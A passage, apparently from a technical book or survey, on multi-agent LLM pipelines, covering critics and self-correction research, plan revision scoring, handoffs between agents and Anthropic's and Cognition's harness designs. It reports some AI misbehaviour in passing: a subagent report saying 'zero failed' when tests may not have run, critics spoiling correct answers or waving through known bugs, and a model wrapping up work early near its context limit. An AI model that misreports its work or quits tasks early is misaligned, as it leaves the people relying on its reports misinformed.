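An agent can pass the next agent its key-value cache, the intermediate results that its model stores at each layer for everything it has processed. The next agent then continues as if it had processed that material itself, so the refiner can use the planner's and critic's internal states without reading a written plan. This works directly only if the agents' models have the same internal structure.

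With Qwen3-8B, a single agent solved 50.0% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The text chain solved 53.3% and LatentMAS 56.7%. There are only 30 problems, so each increase is about one more solved problem. LatentMAS produced 8,953 output tokens and finished in 688 seconds, compared with 38,596 tokens and 2,808 seconds for the text chain. The single agent took 421 seconds. Both chains have the same four roles, so comparing them measures the effect of passing internal states but not how much the refiner contributes.

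The drawback is that nobody can read the plan or its revision. Zou and colleagues added a debug mode in which each agent also writes a text answer from the same context, while the internal states go to the next agent as usual. They checked 100 school mathematics problems by hand. The debug text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was correct, and contained errors in 18 of the 20 where the final answer was wrong. Errors in the debug text are a useful warning sign, but the agent produces this text separately, so it may differ from what the next agent received.

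### Revisions that leave the fault in

A round of criticism can also return nearly the same plan. That is the right outcome for a sound plan, but the revision can still introduce an error that a comparison of the two plans would not reveal. One of the debug traces concerns the total price of some toys, including a doll that costs as much as three action figures. The planner's plan was sound, but the critic wrongly objected that it had left out the price of the doll. The refiner then stated that the doll cost as much as three action figures and a red car. The refined plan itself was to find the individual prices, work out the total for each type and add them up, almost as the planner had written. But the solver used the false price and answered $54 instead of $50.

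In another problem, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return, 60 more leave, and finally all the missing bees come back. The text chain answered that 15 bees return at the end, but the correct number is 75. Its critic had approved the 15 and criticised only the wordy reasoning, so the refiner produced a tidier plan with the same mistake.

The contact-centre loop missed a fault for a different reason. A user asked about calls, but the first step of the plan fetched "interactions", which can also include chats and emails. No pass fixed the mistake, and a person had to correct it. The evaluator is not given the user's question, because leaving it out made the verdicts more consistent. The optimiser is given the question but may fix only what the evaluator has flagged, so more passes would probably not have helped.

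These individual cases don't show how often revision fails in this way, but they suggest that the amount of changed text is a poor measure of progress. It is more useful to list the faults the critic raises and check whether each new version resolves them, though the list won't include faults the critic misses.

### Revising the guesthouse plan

The guesthouse plan runs A and B in parallel, so the data model may lack the column for booking times. Suppose a critic tags A with "missing information". The optimiser makes A wait for B and changes nothing else:

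```
B  rule for unpaid bookings          needs nothing
A  data model                        needs B
C  booking page                      needs A
D  tests for double bookings         needs A
E  payment page                      needs A, B, C
F  run all tests on the whole site   needs C, D, E
```

The new plan takes five rounds instead of four, so the system needs a way to decide whether the edit is worthwhile. A simple score could give five points for each step that has all the information it needs and subtract one point per round. The old plan has five such steps and scores 25 − 4 = 21. The new one has six and scores 30 − 5 = 25. The program then applies this rule:

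```
new = optimiser(best, reasons)
store new, its score and the reasons
if score(new) > score(best): best = new
```

Under this rule, the program accepts the edit. If the optimiser next proposes that D wait for C, the plan would still take five rounds and score 25, so the program keeps the existing version. Unlike the revision flag, this rule can stop a needless edit even after the critic has requested one.

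It also accepts bad edits that raise the score. If the optimiser adds a step to write a welcome email, which the owner never requested, the score rises to 35 − 5 = 30. Scoring the share of well-informed steps instead of their number would fix this. Other flaws in the score are harder to fix. Building E with a made-up booking would cut the plan to four rounds and raise the score to 26, because the score doesn't include the risk of a late mismatch between the two pages.

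An LLM could score the plans instead, but its judgement depends heavily on having a good plan for comparison. Nathan and colleagues measured how often an LLM ranked plans in the same order as people. On whether a plan used all the suitable tools, agreement was 94% when the LLM also saw a reference plan and 60% when it didn't. On whether each tool suited its instruction, the figures were 81% and 65%. Without a reference plan, agreement stayed high only on the more mechanical checks, such as dependencies (96%). A new job like the guesthouse website has no reference plan, so an LLM's score would be least reliable on whether the plan suits the task.

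Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of proposed edits improve the plan, the rest make it worse, and the score identifies the better version 80% of the time. Out of every 100 edits, the rule then accepts 24 good ones and 14 bad ones, so 63% of accepted edits are improvements. If the score is right only 60% of the time, the rule accepts 18 good edits and 28 bad ones, so most accepted edits make the plan worse. Over many rounds, the loop also tends to keep versions that the score overrates.

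Even an accurate score for a plan's text is useful only if better plans lead to better results. Nathan and colleagues tested this on 200 requests, using an LLM to choose the best answer or answers to each. Answers based on human-checked plans were among the best for 58.7% of the requests, compared with 42.75% for a system without explicit plans and 33.3% for one with LLM-written plans. But on 100 real customer requests, LLM-written plans did better than no plan.

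Revision becomes harder once work has started. If the critic flags the missing column only after A is finished, the optimiser has to add a step that changes the tables, and C and D must wait for it. The score should count only the remaining rounds and any finished work that must be redone. Going back to an earlier version of the plan would not restore the old tables, so the harness also needs saved copies of the files and a record of which plan version each step followed. Nathan and colleagues name rollback and partial recomputation as safeguards for a future version of their loop that revises plans while the tools are running.

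## The critic: judging plans and results

A critic can miss a fault, which then stays in the plan or result, or report one that doesn't exist, in which case the optimiser or executor may damage sound work while trying to fix it. How often each error happens depends on the critic's skill and the information it has, which ranges from only its own earlier work to a formal description of every possible step.

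### A model that rereads its own work

In the simplest arrangement, the program prompts the model that wrote the plan or result to check it for errors within the same conversation. This catches errors visible in the text, such as a miscalculated total or a step that contradicts an earlier one. It is weaker on misunderstandings, because the model checks its work using the same mistaken assumption that caused the error. For example, a guesthouse agent that assumes the day of departure counts as an occupied night will probably approve a data model that counts it.

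A common remedy is to start a new session, so that the critic sees the work but not the conversation behind it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code modules and tutorials, each with five planted errors. The score, F1, combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that match a planted error. Opus scored 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In an earlier experiment by Song, a second round of review found no more of the planted errors and produced 62% more false alarms.

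Planted errors can't fully reveal whether a model overlooks its own mistakes, because the model didn't make those errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tests this more directly, using questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six, in a new session and without knowing which model had written them. Some models approve more answers in general, and some produce errors that are harder to spot. Even after adjusting for both, a model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written the answer itself. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reasoning about audio recordings, where most of the stronger critics judged their own reasoning less accurately than that of other models. Two of the models tested judged their own more accurately.

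*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and models on flawed chains of reasoning. Both found it harder to notice a missing premise than a contradiction or an invented fact, which a reader can point to in the text. The missing column for booking times in the guesthouse data model is an omission of this kind.

### A second model

A model with different training should miss different errors. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 scored about as well as Opus did in a new session, but the two found partly different errors. Both models found 41% of the planted errors that at least one of them found, compared with 52% for separate reviews by the same model. Together, one review by each model found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%.

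Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than just a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored below even Opus reviewing its own work in the original session. The mixed pair also missed more than 40% of the errors, so its approval would be weak evidence that a piece of work is sound.

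Errors in a strong model's work can be hard for any critic to find. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the steps of their own and each other's solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Claude approved nearly everything, while GPT-5 and Gemini each detected the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini may therefore have missed its own errors because they were harder to see, rather than because it has the same blind spots when checking a solution as when writing one.

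A weaker model can also mislead a stronger one. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after seeing each other's worked solutions. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, but Llama's fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Llama corrected 32 wrong answers but replaced 114 right ones with wrong ones. The models saw solutions rather than critiques, but a critic that proposes a fix creates the same risk.

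### A rubric, tools or a sound verifier

A rubric is a list of faults to look for or qualities to score. It can draw the critic's attention to omissions, such as a step that lacks the information it needs, but it doesn't give the critic any new facts about the work.

Tools give a critic information that neither the code's author nor a critic that only reads the code has. For example, a critic that can run the guesthouse website can try to book the same room twice and see whether the second booking goes through. It will still miss any problem it doesn't test for, and its tests can share the author's misreading of the task.

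A sound verifier never passes an answer that is wrong on the property it tests. A plan validator, for example, takes a formal description of the possible actions and applies the plan one action at a time. It checks that each action's preconditions hold and that the goal is achieved after the last action. If the plan fails, a validator such as VAL reports the first impossible step and its unmet preconditions, so the planner can start the repair there.

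The guesthouse could use a database rule that refuses any booking that overlaps another for the same room, so that no mistake in the booking page could cause a double booking. But the guarantee covers only the property as stated. If the rule treats the day of departure as occupied, it will turn away guests who want to arrive that day, even though they could have had the room. No such rule can check whether the page is pleasant to use, so a long job usually needs verifiers for some properties and less reliable critics for the rest.

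### How accuracy changes over repeated rounds

A simple model illustrates how misses and false alarms combine. Let

- a be the chance that the current version is correct
- h be the share of faulty versions that the critic flags
- r be the chance that a flagged fault gets repaired
- f be the share of correct versions that the critic wrongly flags
- d be the chance that a false alarm leads to damage.

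After one round of criticism and revision, the chance that the version is correct is

a′ = a(1 − fd) + (1 − a)hr

The first term covers correct versions that survive the round, and the second covers faulty versions that the round repairs. Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage balance, which happens at

a = hr / (hr + fd)

With the invented values h = 0.7, r = 0.5, f = 0.2 and d = 0.3, the critic repairs 35% of faulty versions and spoils 6% of correct ones, so the limit is 0.35/0.41, or about 0.85. If the first draft has a 0.60 chance of being correct, that chance rises to 0.70 after one round, 0.77 after two and 0.80 after three. If the chance starts at 0.95, which is above the limit, it falls to 0.91 after one round and 0.89 after two.

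Halving the false alarms in this example raises the limit to 0.92, whereas catching every fault raises it only to 0.89. When drafts are usually right, a more cautious critic can help more than a more thorough one. Reitich expresses this as a break-even condition, under which criticism helps only if the share of faulty drafts it repairs is more than a/(1 − a) times the share of correct drafts it spoils, where a is the share of drafts that are correct. That multiplier is 3 when 75% of drafts are correct and 19 when 95% are. The critic in the example spoils 6% of correct drafts, so it can't help when 95% are correct, because it would have to repair more than 114% of the faulty ones.

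Measured rates show the same effect. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models answer questions and then reconsider their answers without any new information. Four of the 82 combinations of model and task appear below. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a text.

| Model and task | Correct at first | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
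|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed correct answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, but its accuracy still rose because it had few correct answers to begin with. Reconsidering lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations.

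The formula assumes that rounds are independent, so a critic that missed a fault in one round has the same chance of catching it in the next. The distance to the limit then shrinks by the same factor each round (0.59 in the example). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula of the same form and reports that it closely predicts accuracy over several rounds from measurements of just one.

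Shared blind spots may keep this from holding everywhere. Suppose the critic never does any damage but always misses the same 30% of faults. Accuracy that starts at 0.60 then stops at 0.88, because 30% of the initial 0.40 chance of error never goes away. If the misses were independent from round to round, accuracy would approach 1. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) develops a fuller model with such an error floor, though it describes a completely fixed blind spot as unrealistic.

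The chance of repair can also change as the easy faults disappear. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model stopped improving after one round, having corrected 20% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds. The paper's hypothesis is that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. If the hypothesis is right, a value of r measured on a weak model's work would be too high for a strong model's.

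Finding a fault and repairing it are separate abilities. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models answered multiple-choice questions about mathematics and reading, and could then revise their answers. They changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could partly tell which were wrong, but their accuracy hardly improved. In a further test with guidance about which answers to revise, some models corrected only 17% of their wrong answers, although a random second guess would have corrected 33%. For such models, a better critic would achieve little without a better optimiser.

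### The dispute over self-correction

Self-Refine and Reflexion made self-criticism popular in 2023, and researchers soon disputed whether it works for reasoning. Huang and colleagues argued that models generally can't correct their own reasoning without outside information. Reitich reanalyses their test of GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K problems. After one round of self-correction, the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 must therefore have spoiled between 8 and 17 correct answers, while fixing between none and all of the 9 wrong ones. The published totals don't allow a more precise estimate.

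Huang and colleagues also tested a version in which the program had the right answers and asked for a revision only when GPT-4 was wrong. The number of correct answers rose from 191 to 195. This version sets the formula's false-alarm rate f to zero, so a round can't reduce the number of correct answers. Experiments of this kind overstate what a deployed agent can do, because a deployed program doesn't have the right answers to check against.

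Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati made a similar case about planning. According to *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, they found that self-criticism made plans worse, while feedback from a sound external verifier made them better. People had expected self-criticism to work because checking a plan is usually easier than writing one. That is true for a program that simulates every action, but an LLM can approve a plan without simulating the actions.

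These findings led to the LLM-Modulo proposal of 2024, in which an LLM suggests plans and sound verifiers check whether they are correct. If a plan fails, the LLM receives the reasons and tries again. However often the LLM is wrong, the verifiers will not accept a bad plan if they cover everything that matters. With a verifier that catches every fault and raises no false alarms, the formula reduces to a′ = a + (1 − a)r. At r = 0.5, a draft that starts at 0.60 reaches 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 after one, two and three rounds. The loop can still fail if the LLM never finds a valid plan, and if none exists it will continue until the budget runs out. LLM-Modulo also needs somebody to write the formal description, which is practical for logistics but much less so for a booking website.

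Later evidence has weakened the strongest version of the sceptical claim. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of commonsense, mathematics and programming tasks, reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 consistently improve their answers by refining them, though the gains shrink in later rounds. Almost half of Zhang's combinations lost accuracy, but some gained more than 25 points. Self-correction can work without outside information, but developers can't assume it will for a particular model and task.

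### Critics of plans in 2026

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested criticism on two kinds of planning, in which a model either writes a complete plan before acting or chooses only the next one to three actions after seeing the results so far. Six open-weight models each produced a first attempt, received one critique and revised. The critique came from either the same model or a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half the critiques used a rubric of six error types: misunderstood goals, unfinished tasks, broken constraints, faulty logic, misused tools and invented facts.

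The table shows the change in the share of correct plans, averaged over the six models.

| Critic | Complete plans (22.9% correct at first) | Next actions (71.2% correct at first) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no rubric | +3.4 points | −7.9 points |
| Same model, rubric | +21.7 points | −5.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no rubric | +14.8 points | +3.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, rubric | +30.8 points | +4.7 points |

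Self-criticism improved results on complete plans, where most first attempts were wrong, but worsened them on next actions, where most were right. The formula predicts this pattern, although the two tasks also differ in other ways. The stronger critic did not lower any model's score on either task. In a typical harmful revision, the first attempt correctly called a tool to convert text such as "5-15 years" into numbers. The critique suggested skipping this step for efficiency, and the revised version used numbers that no tool had produced.

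The rubric had a large effect on complete plans, but an LLM judge scored them using the same six error types. A revision written to satisfy the rubric might score better without being much more useful. Sun and colleagues therefore also ran plans in two simulated environments, ToolSandbox and τ²-bench, where agents use tools on behalf of a user. After one round of criticism from Gemini 3 Pro, the share of plans the judge rated correct rose by 10.5 to 40.5 percentage points. Criticism also improved the agents' results in the environments in all six comparisons, but by much less than the judge's scores suggested. Results rose by 3.4 to 5.5 points out of 100 on ToolSandbox and by 0.03 to 0.07 on τ²-bench, where the average reward had been about 0.6.

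*Testing the Planning Claims* checks every action with a plan validator instead of an LLM judge. The tasks, such as stacking blocks or assigning patients to hospital beds, are written in plain language, but each has a hidden formal description. Only 40 of the 50 tasks have a solution. In one set of tests, the models wrote a complete plan, with or without up to three rounds of self-refinement. In the other, they acted step by step using ReAct, with or without a critic that had to approve every action. The critic was the same model in a separate call. An impossible action ended the run.

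| Model | Plan | Plan, self-refined | ReAct | ReAct with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 57.5% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 22.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

With 40 tasks, a five-point difference is two tasks, and none of these differences is statistically significant. The results are better evidence that criticism brought no large gain than that it did harm. The self-refinement test was also narrow, because the critique could report only wrong names, wrong arguments and formatting errors.

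The ReAct critic could object to anything, yet 66% of runs on solvable tasks still ended with an impossible action, compared with 67% without the critic. It read the same history as the agent and couldn't look up the current state, so it had no independent way to tell when the agent was wrong. Its rejections used up steps, and the share of runs that ran out of them rose from 0.6% to 15%. It also approved attempts at impossible tasks. Plain ReAct recognised an unsolvable task in 5 of 40 runs, and ReAct with the critic in none. All four models are older and don't reason at length before answering, so newer critics might do better. A validator that checked each action before it ran would have caught every impossible one, though the experiment didn't test whether the agents could then have recovered.

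*SAGE* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic to filter plans and training problems. It trains one small model to write problems, plan solutions, solve the problems and act as the critic. The critic scores each plan from 1 to 10, which the program converts to a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.3, the program discards the plan and the solver works without one. New problems must score at least 0.7 to enter the training set. A comparison with the known answer or a set of program tests, rather than the critic, determines whether an answer is correct.

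This design limits the damage from a false alarm, since the solver can still find the answer after a sound plan is lost. Over nine mathematics and programming benchmarks, SAGE raised Qwen-2.5-7B's average score from 47.6% to 50.1%, but Qwen-3-4B's only from 55.7% to 55.9%. How much the gate contributed is unclear. Leaving the critic untrained lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's average from 42.0% to 40.4%, almost entirely because of programming tasks, but that test kept the gate in place. The critic's training also rewarded only correct formatting of the score, not its accuracy. As training continued, the accepted problems grew to more than 20,000, while accuracy on held-out problems fell from a peak of 69.5% to 61.6%. The critic's approval evidently didn't ensure that the new problems were useful for training.

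### Criticism on easy tasks

If false alarms are the main danger, criticism should do the most harm on tasks that a model already handles well. Snorkel AI's *The self-critique paradox* (2025) reports a test of this on 50 visual reasoning tasks, with five rounds of self-criticism. On tasks where each model initially scored at least 75%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell from 98.1% to 56.9%, and the average for OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 94.2% to 78.4%. In one case, the critic changed a correct "yes" to "no" because of a two-pixel difference that didn't exist. On tasks where the models initially scored below 35%, Claude rose from 0% to 60% and o4-mini from 0% to 20%.

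Claude's easy and hard tasks ended at almost the same accuracy, as the formula predicts when the rates are the same for both, but o4-mini's did not. The hard group contained only a handful of tasks, and Snorkel AI sorted the tasks by their first scores, so some scores would have moved towards the middle even without a critic. That is unlikely to explain a fall of 41 points, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

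The wording of the request also affects whether a model abandons a correct answer. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 changed 4 of its 20 correct answers, a small sample, when asked "Are you sure?" It changed none when given a critique of its reasoning that didn't suggest the answer was wrong. Zhang compared five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider the same answers on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request did the least harm, and more forceful instructions to change the answer caused more errors than they fixed. A prompt that tells a critic to find at least three problems would therefore be risky for work that may have none.

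A system can protect easy tasks by first deciding whether to ask for a revision. Zhang trained a gate to make this decision from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the gate selected raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on a task about cause and correlation, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and the gate blocked the entire gain. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the data used to tune some gates may not have been fully separate from the test data.

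A critic can also compare options without rewriting anything. In *SPIRAL* (Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues), a planner proposes possible next steps, a simulator predicts their results, and a critic scores them. The scores determine which branches the search explores further. With Llama 4 Maverick on a set of everyday tool-use tasks, success on multi-step tasks was 79.5%, compared with at most 50.2% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. On single-step tasks, it was 93.6%, compared with 89.2%. These comparisons test the search, simulator and critic together, so they don't show how much the critic added. A wrong score can still steer the search away from a good step, but the step stays in the tree and the search can return to it later.

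## Sharing work and memory among agents over hours or days

A critic's verdict has no effect unless it reaches an agent that can act on it. In a short run it usually does, because the roles share one conversation or a program passes text straight from one to the next. A job that lasts for days fills many context windows. Most of the agents working on it start after the important decisions and never see the discussion behind them, so anything they need to know has to be in a message or a file.

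### What agents pass to each other

The first thing one role passes to another is an assignment. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that sends subagents to search the web in parallel. Early on, the lead agent gave them short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each assignment needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

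When subagents pass their results through the lead agent as text, detail can be lost each time the results are restated. Anthropic therefore suggests that subagents save long results, such as code or reports, to files and return only a reference to them. This also saves the tokens that copying would use.

A report on finished work has to cover what the agent didn't do. *I told a sub agent to check before committing* (2026), a developer's account of working with chains of agents, gives the example of a report that "zero failed", which is true if every test passes but also if nobody runs the tests. Another sentence in the report revealed the gap, and the developer notes that a routine summary would probably have cut it.

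When work spans many sessions, agents can store progress in the project's own files. In Anthropic's first harness for long coding jobs, one agent turned a specification into a task list and another implemented the features one at a time. A developer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* says this worked because of structured feature descriptions, compulsory tests, a saved version after each piece of progress, and a script that starts every session with a working application.

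The agents also need to agree on what "done" means. A finished booking page could be one that loads, or one that refuses to sell the same night twice. For the guesthouse, the executor of step C might leave this file for the executor of the payment page:

```
Task       C, booking page
Done when  a guest can book any free room
           the page refuses a second booking for the same night
           a new guest can arrive on another guest's departure day
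Tests      11 passed, 0 failed, 2 not run (no payment service yet)
Decided    a stay is an arrival date and a departure date
Open       unpaid bookings don't lapse yet
```

The "Decided" line is the easiest to leave out because the choice may have seemed too obvious to mention. Without it, the payment page might try to read a number of nights that the booking page never stores.

### Long, compressed and fresh contexts

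An agent that stores its whole history in one context keeps all of it until it reaches the context limit, but it may use that history less well. Anthropic says that as the context grows, models stay capable but gradually become less precise at finding information and reasoning across distant passages.

A long context also costs more, because the harness sends the whole history back to the model in every round. If each round adds t tokens, n rounds process about

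t × n(n + 1)/2

input tokens. With 1,000 new tokens per round, 200 rounds process 20.1 million tokens, although the final history is only 200,000 tokens long. Four fresh sessions of 50 rounds process 5.1 million, plus 0.75 million if each of the last three starts with a 5,000-token handoff. Caching, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation, makes the repeated tokens cheaper but doesn't remove them. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* projects from a metered run that one agent auditing a 2.4-million-token codebase would process about 300 million tokens, at a cost of roughly $300 with caching and $1,800 without. Doubleword sells an alternative, so its choice of example deserves some caution.

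After compaction, the same agent continues from a summary and may be unable to notice what is missing from it. If the guesthouse owner mentioned early on that the attic room closes in winter, a summary written during work on the payment page could easily omit it. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, considered this risk serious enough to train a separate model to choose what to keep.

A context reset ends the session and starts a new agent that reads the current state from files. The reset loses anything that wasn't written down, including the reasons for rejecting an approach, so the new agent may try the same approach again. However, the new agent has a short context and no confusion left over from the earlier session. Anthropic found resets essential with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it estimated to be its context limit, a behaviour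 Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't stop this behaviour, but resets did, although they used more tokens, added delay and made the harness more complicated.

Very long projects practically have to use many contexts. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents* uses another Anthropic experiment as a teaching example. In it, 16 parallel agents wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines in roughly 2,000 sessions over two weeks. The agents read 2 billion tokens, and the project cost just under $20,000.

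Some systems also keep notes that outlast any one job. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns and edits the memories. Such notes can save later agents from rediscovering what earlier agents learned. But a wrong note would also reach every later agent, so somebody has to correct and prune the notes.

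### Anthropic's harness for building applications

The harness from March 2026 grew out of an experiment with web page design. A generator wrote a page, and an evaluator operated it in a browser, scored it on four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) and wrote a critique. The loop ran for 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but the harness's developer, whom InfoQ identifies as Prithvi Rajasekaran, regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Even the first drafts, written before any criticism, were better than pages made without the criteria, so some of the improvement came from telling the generator what good design meant.

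For complete applications, Rajasekaran added the planner that expands a short request into a specification. The generator then built one feature per sprint. Because the specification deliberately left out technical detail, the generator and evaluator agreed on a "sprint contract" before each sprint. The generator proposed what to build and how to check it, the evaluator reviewed the proposal, and they revised it until both accepted it. One agent wrote to a file, and the other replied in that file or a new one. The contract for the third sprint, on a level editor for games, had 27 criteria.

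After building the feature, the generator checked its own work and passed it to the evaluator. The evaluator operated the running application to check it against the contract, testing its buttons, server and database contents. It reported bugs and scored the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If a sprint failed, the evaluator sent it back with detailed feedback.

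This evaluator took several rounds of tuning. Early versions found real problems but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. They also tested only the obvious cases. Rajasekaran searched the logs for verdicts that a person would have disagreed with and changed the prompt. The evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

Rajasekaran compared the harness with a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, by asking each for a program for making retro video games. The harness cost more than 20 times as much. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness planned 16 features over ten sprints and produced a playable game, although the character sank into a platform and one level had a wall too high to jump.

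This is a company's report of one request, judged by the person who built the harness. The single agent didn't have the longer specification and had a much smaller budget. With 20 times the money and an instruction to test the controls, it might have fixed them. The comparison is good evidence that the full setup can produce a better application, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the roles and how much from the extra work.

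Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness. Cutting many parts at once lowered the quality and made it hard to tell which parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran next removed them one at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 came out during this work, and the table shows how the design changed with the model.

| Part | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Yes | No | No |
| Division of the build | One feature at a time | Sprints with contracts | One continuous build |
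| Source of the specification | The user | Planner | Planner |
| Separate evaluator | No | After every sprint | After the build |

The planner was kept because without it the generator started building at once and produced fewer features. The evaluator was unnecessary when Opus 4.6 could do the work reliably by itself, but it still helped with harder parts. This fits the break-even condition for critics, since better first drafts leave less to repair.

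The simplified harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124, with the generator working coherently for more than two hours. The evaluator's first review found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. Its second review found that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound. The evaluator could not judge the music because Claude can't hear.

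### The argument for a single writer

Only one agent wrote code in Anthropic's harness. Walden Yan of Cognition had argued for roughly this arrangement in a June 2025 essay, *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Yan's first principle, as *Cognition / Devin* summarises it, is that agents should share full traces, not just individual messages. The second, which Yan explains in the jxnl.co interview *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), is that actions carry implicit decisions, and agents unaware of each other's decisions will make conflicting ones.

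In Yan's example, subagents build a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario, and another draws a bird that belongs in a different game. Cosine's *You Should Build Multi-Agents*, from a competing company, calls the example a straw man. A better briefing would indeed have prevented that mistake.

The argument still holds when two executors receive everything the main agent has seen and then work in parallel. Each soon makes choices about names, formats and unusual cases that the other can't see. Many of these choices come up only during the work, so nobody could have listed them all beforehand. In the guesthouse plan, steps C and D run at the same time. The booking page might store a stay as an arrival date and a number of nights while the tests look for a departure date, even though both follow the plan.

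If two executors working independently make the same choice 95% of the time, they will agree on all of 20 such choices only 36% of the time (0.95^20). A critic may catch a mismatch later, but then one of the two finished pieces has to change, and the agent that changes it needs to understand the reasons behind both.

Yan's remedy is to run agents in sequence, give each one the full history of earlier work, and compress that history when it gets too long. This is slower. Yan accepts subagents that only read, for example to search a codebase, though their findings can also contradict each other. In Yan's view, agents won't work together usefully until models are better at judging what information another agent has and what it needs.

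Kellogg (2025) replies in *The Case Against Multi-Agents* that Cognition's own design isn't really a single agent, because a model that compresses context for another model is already a second agent. That is fair as a matter of definition, but it doesn't answer the objection to parallel writing.

Anthropic's research system, published a day after Yan's essay, seemed a stronger counterexample. Its lead agent saves a plan to memory because the system cuts off contexts longer than 200,000 tokens. The lead agent typically starts three to five subagents, waits for their findings and decides whether to search further. A separate agent then matches the claims in the report to their sources. On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. In one task, the single agent ran a slow series of searches and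 failed to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500.

The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use accounted for 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. A controlled study by Tran and Kiela, summarised by Observatory Agent Phenomenology, found that single agents matched or beat teams on multi-step reasoning when both had the same token budget.

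Using more agents could also be wasteful. Early versions of Anthropic's research system started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, so Anthropic added rules to the prompt, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls to look up a fact and using more than 10 subagents only for complex research.

The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggested. Anthropic wrote that most coding is a poor fit for teams of agents, because fewer coding tasks can run in parallel and agents aren't yet good at coordinating in real time. Plushcap's *How and when to build multi agent systems* reports that LangChain, which makes software for building agents, distinguished between reading and writing. Agents can read the same web page without affecting each other, but they will interfere with each other if they edit the same file.

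In April 2026, Yan revised the argument. Cognition now holds that a narrower class of multi-agent systems works, "where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning one agent makes all the changes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes the systems Cognition runs, including one in which a reviewer reads Devin's code without seeing the conversation that produced it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, and 58% of them are severe.

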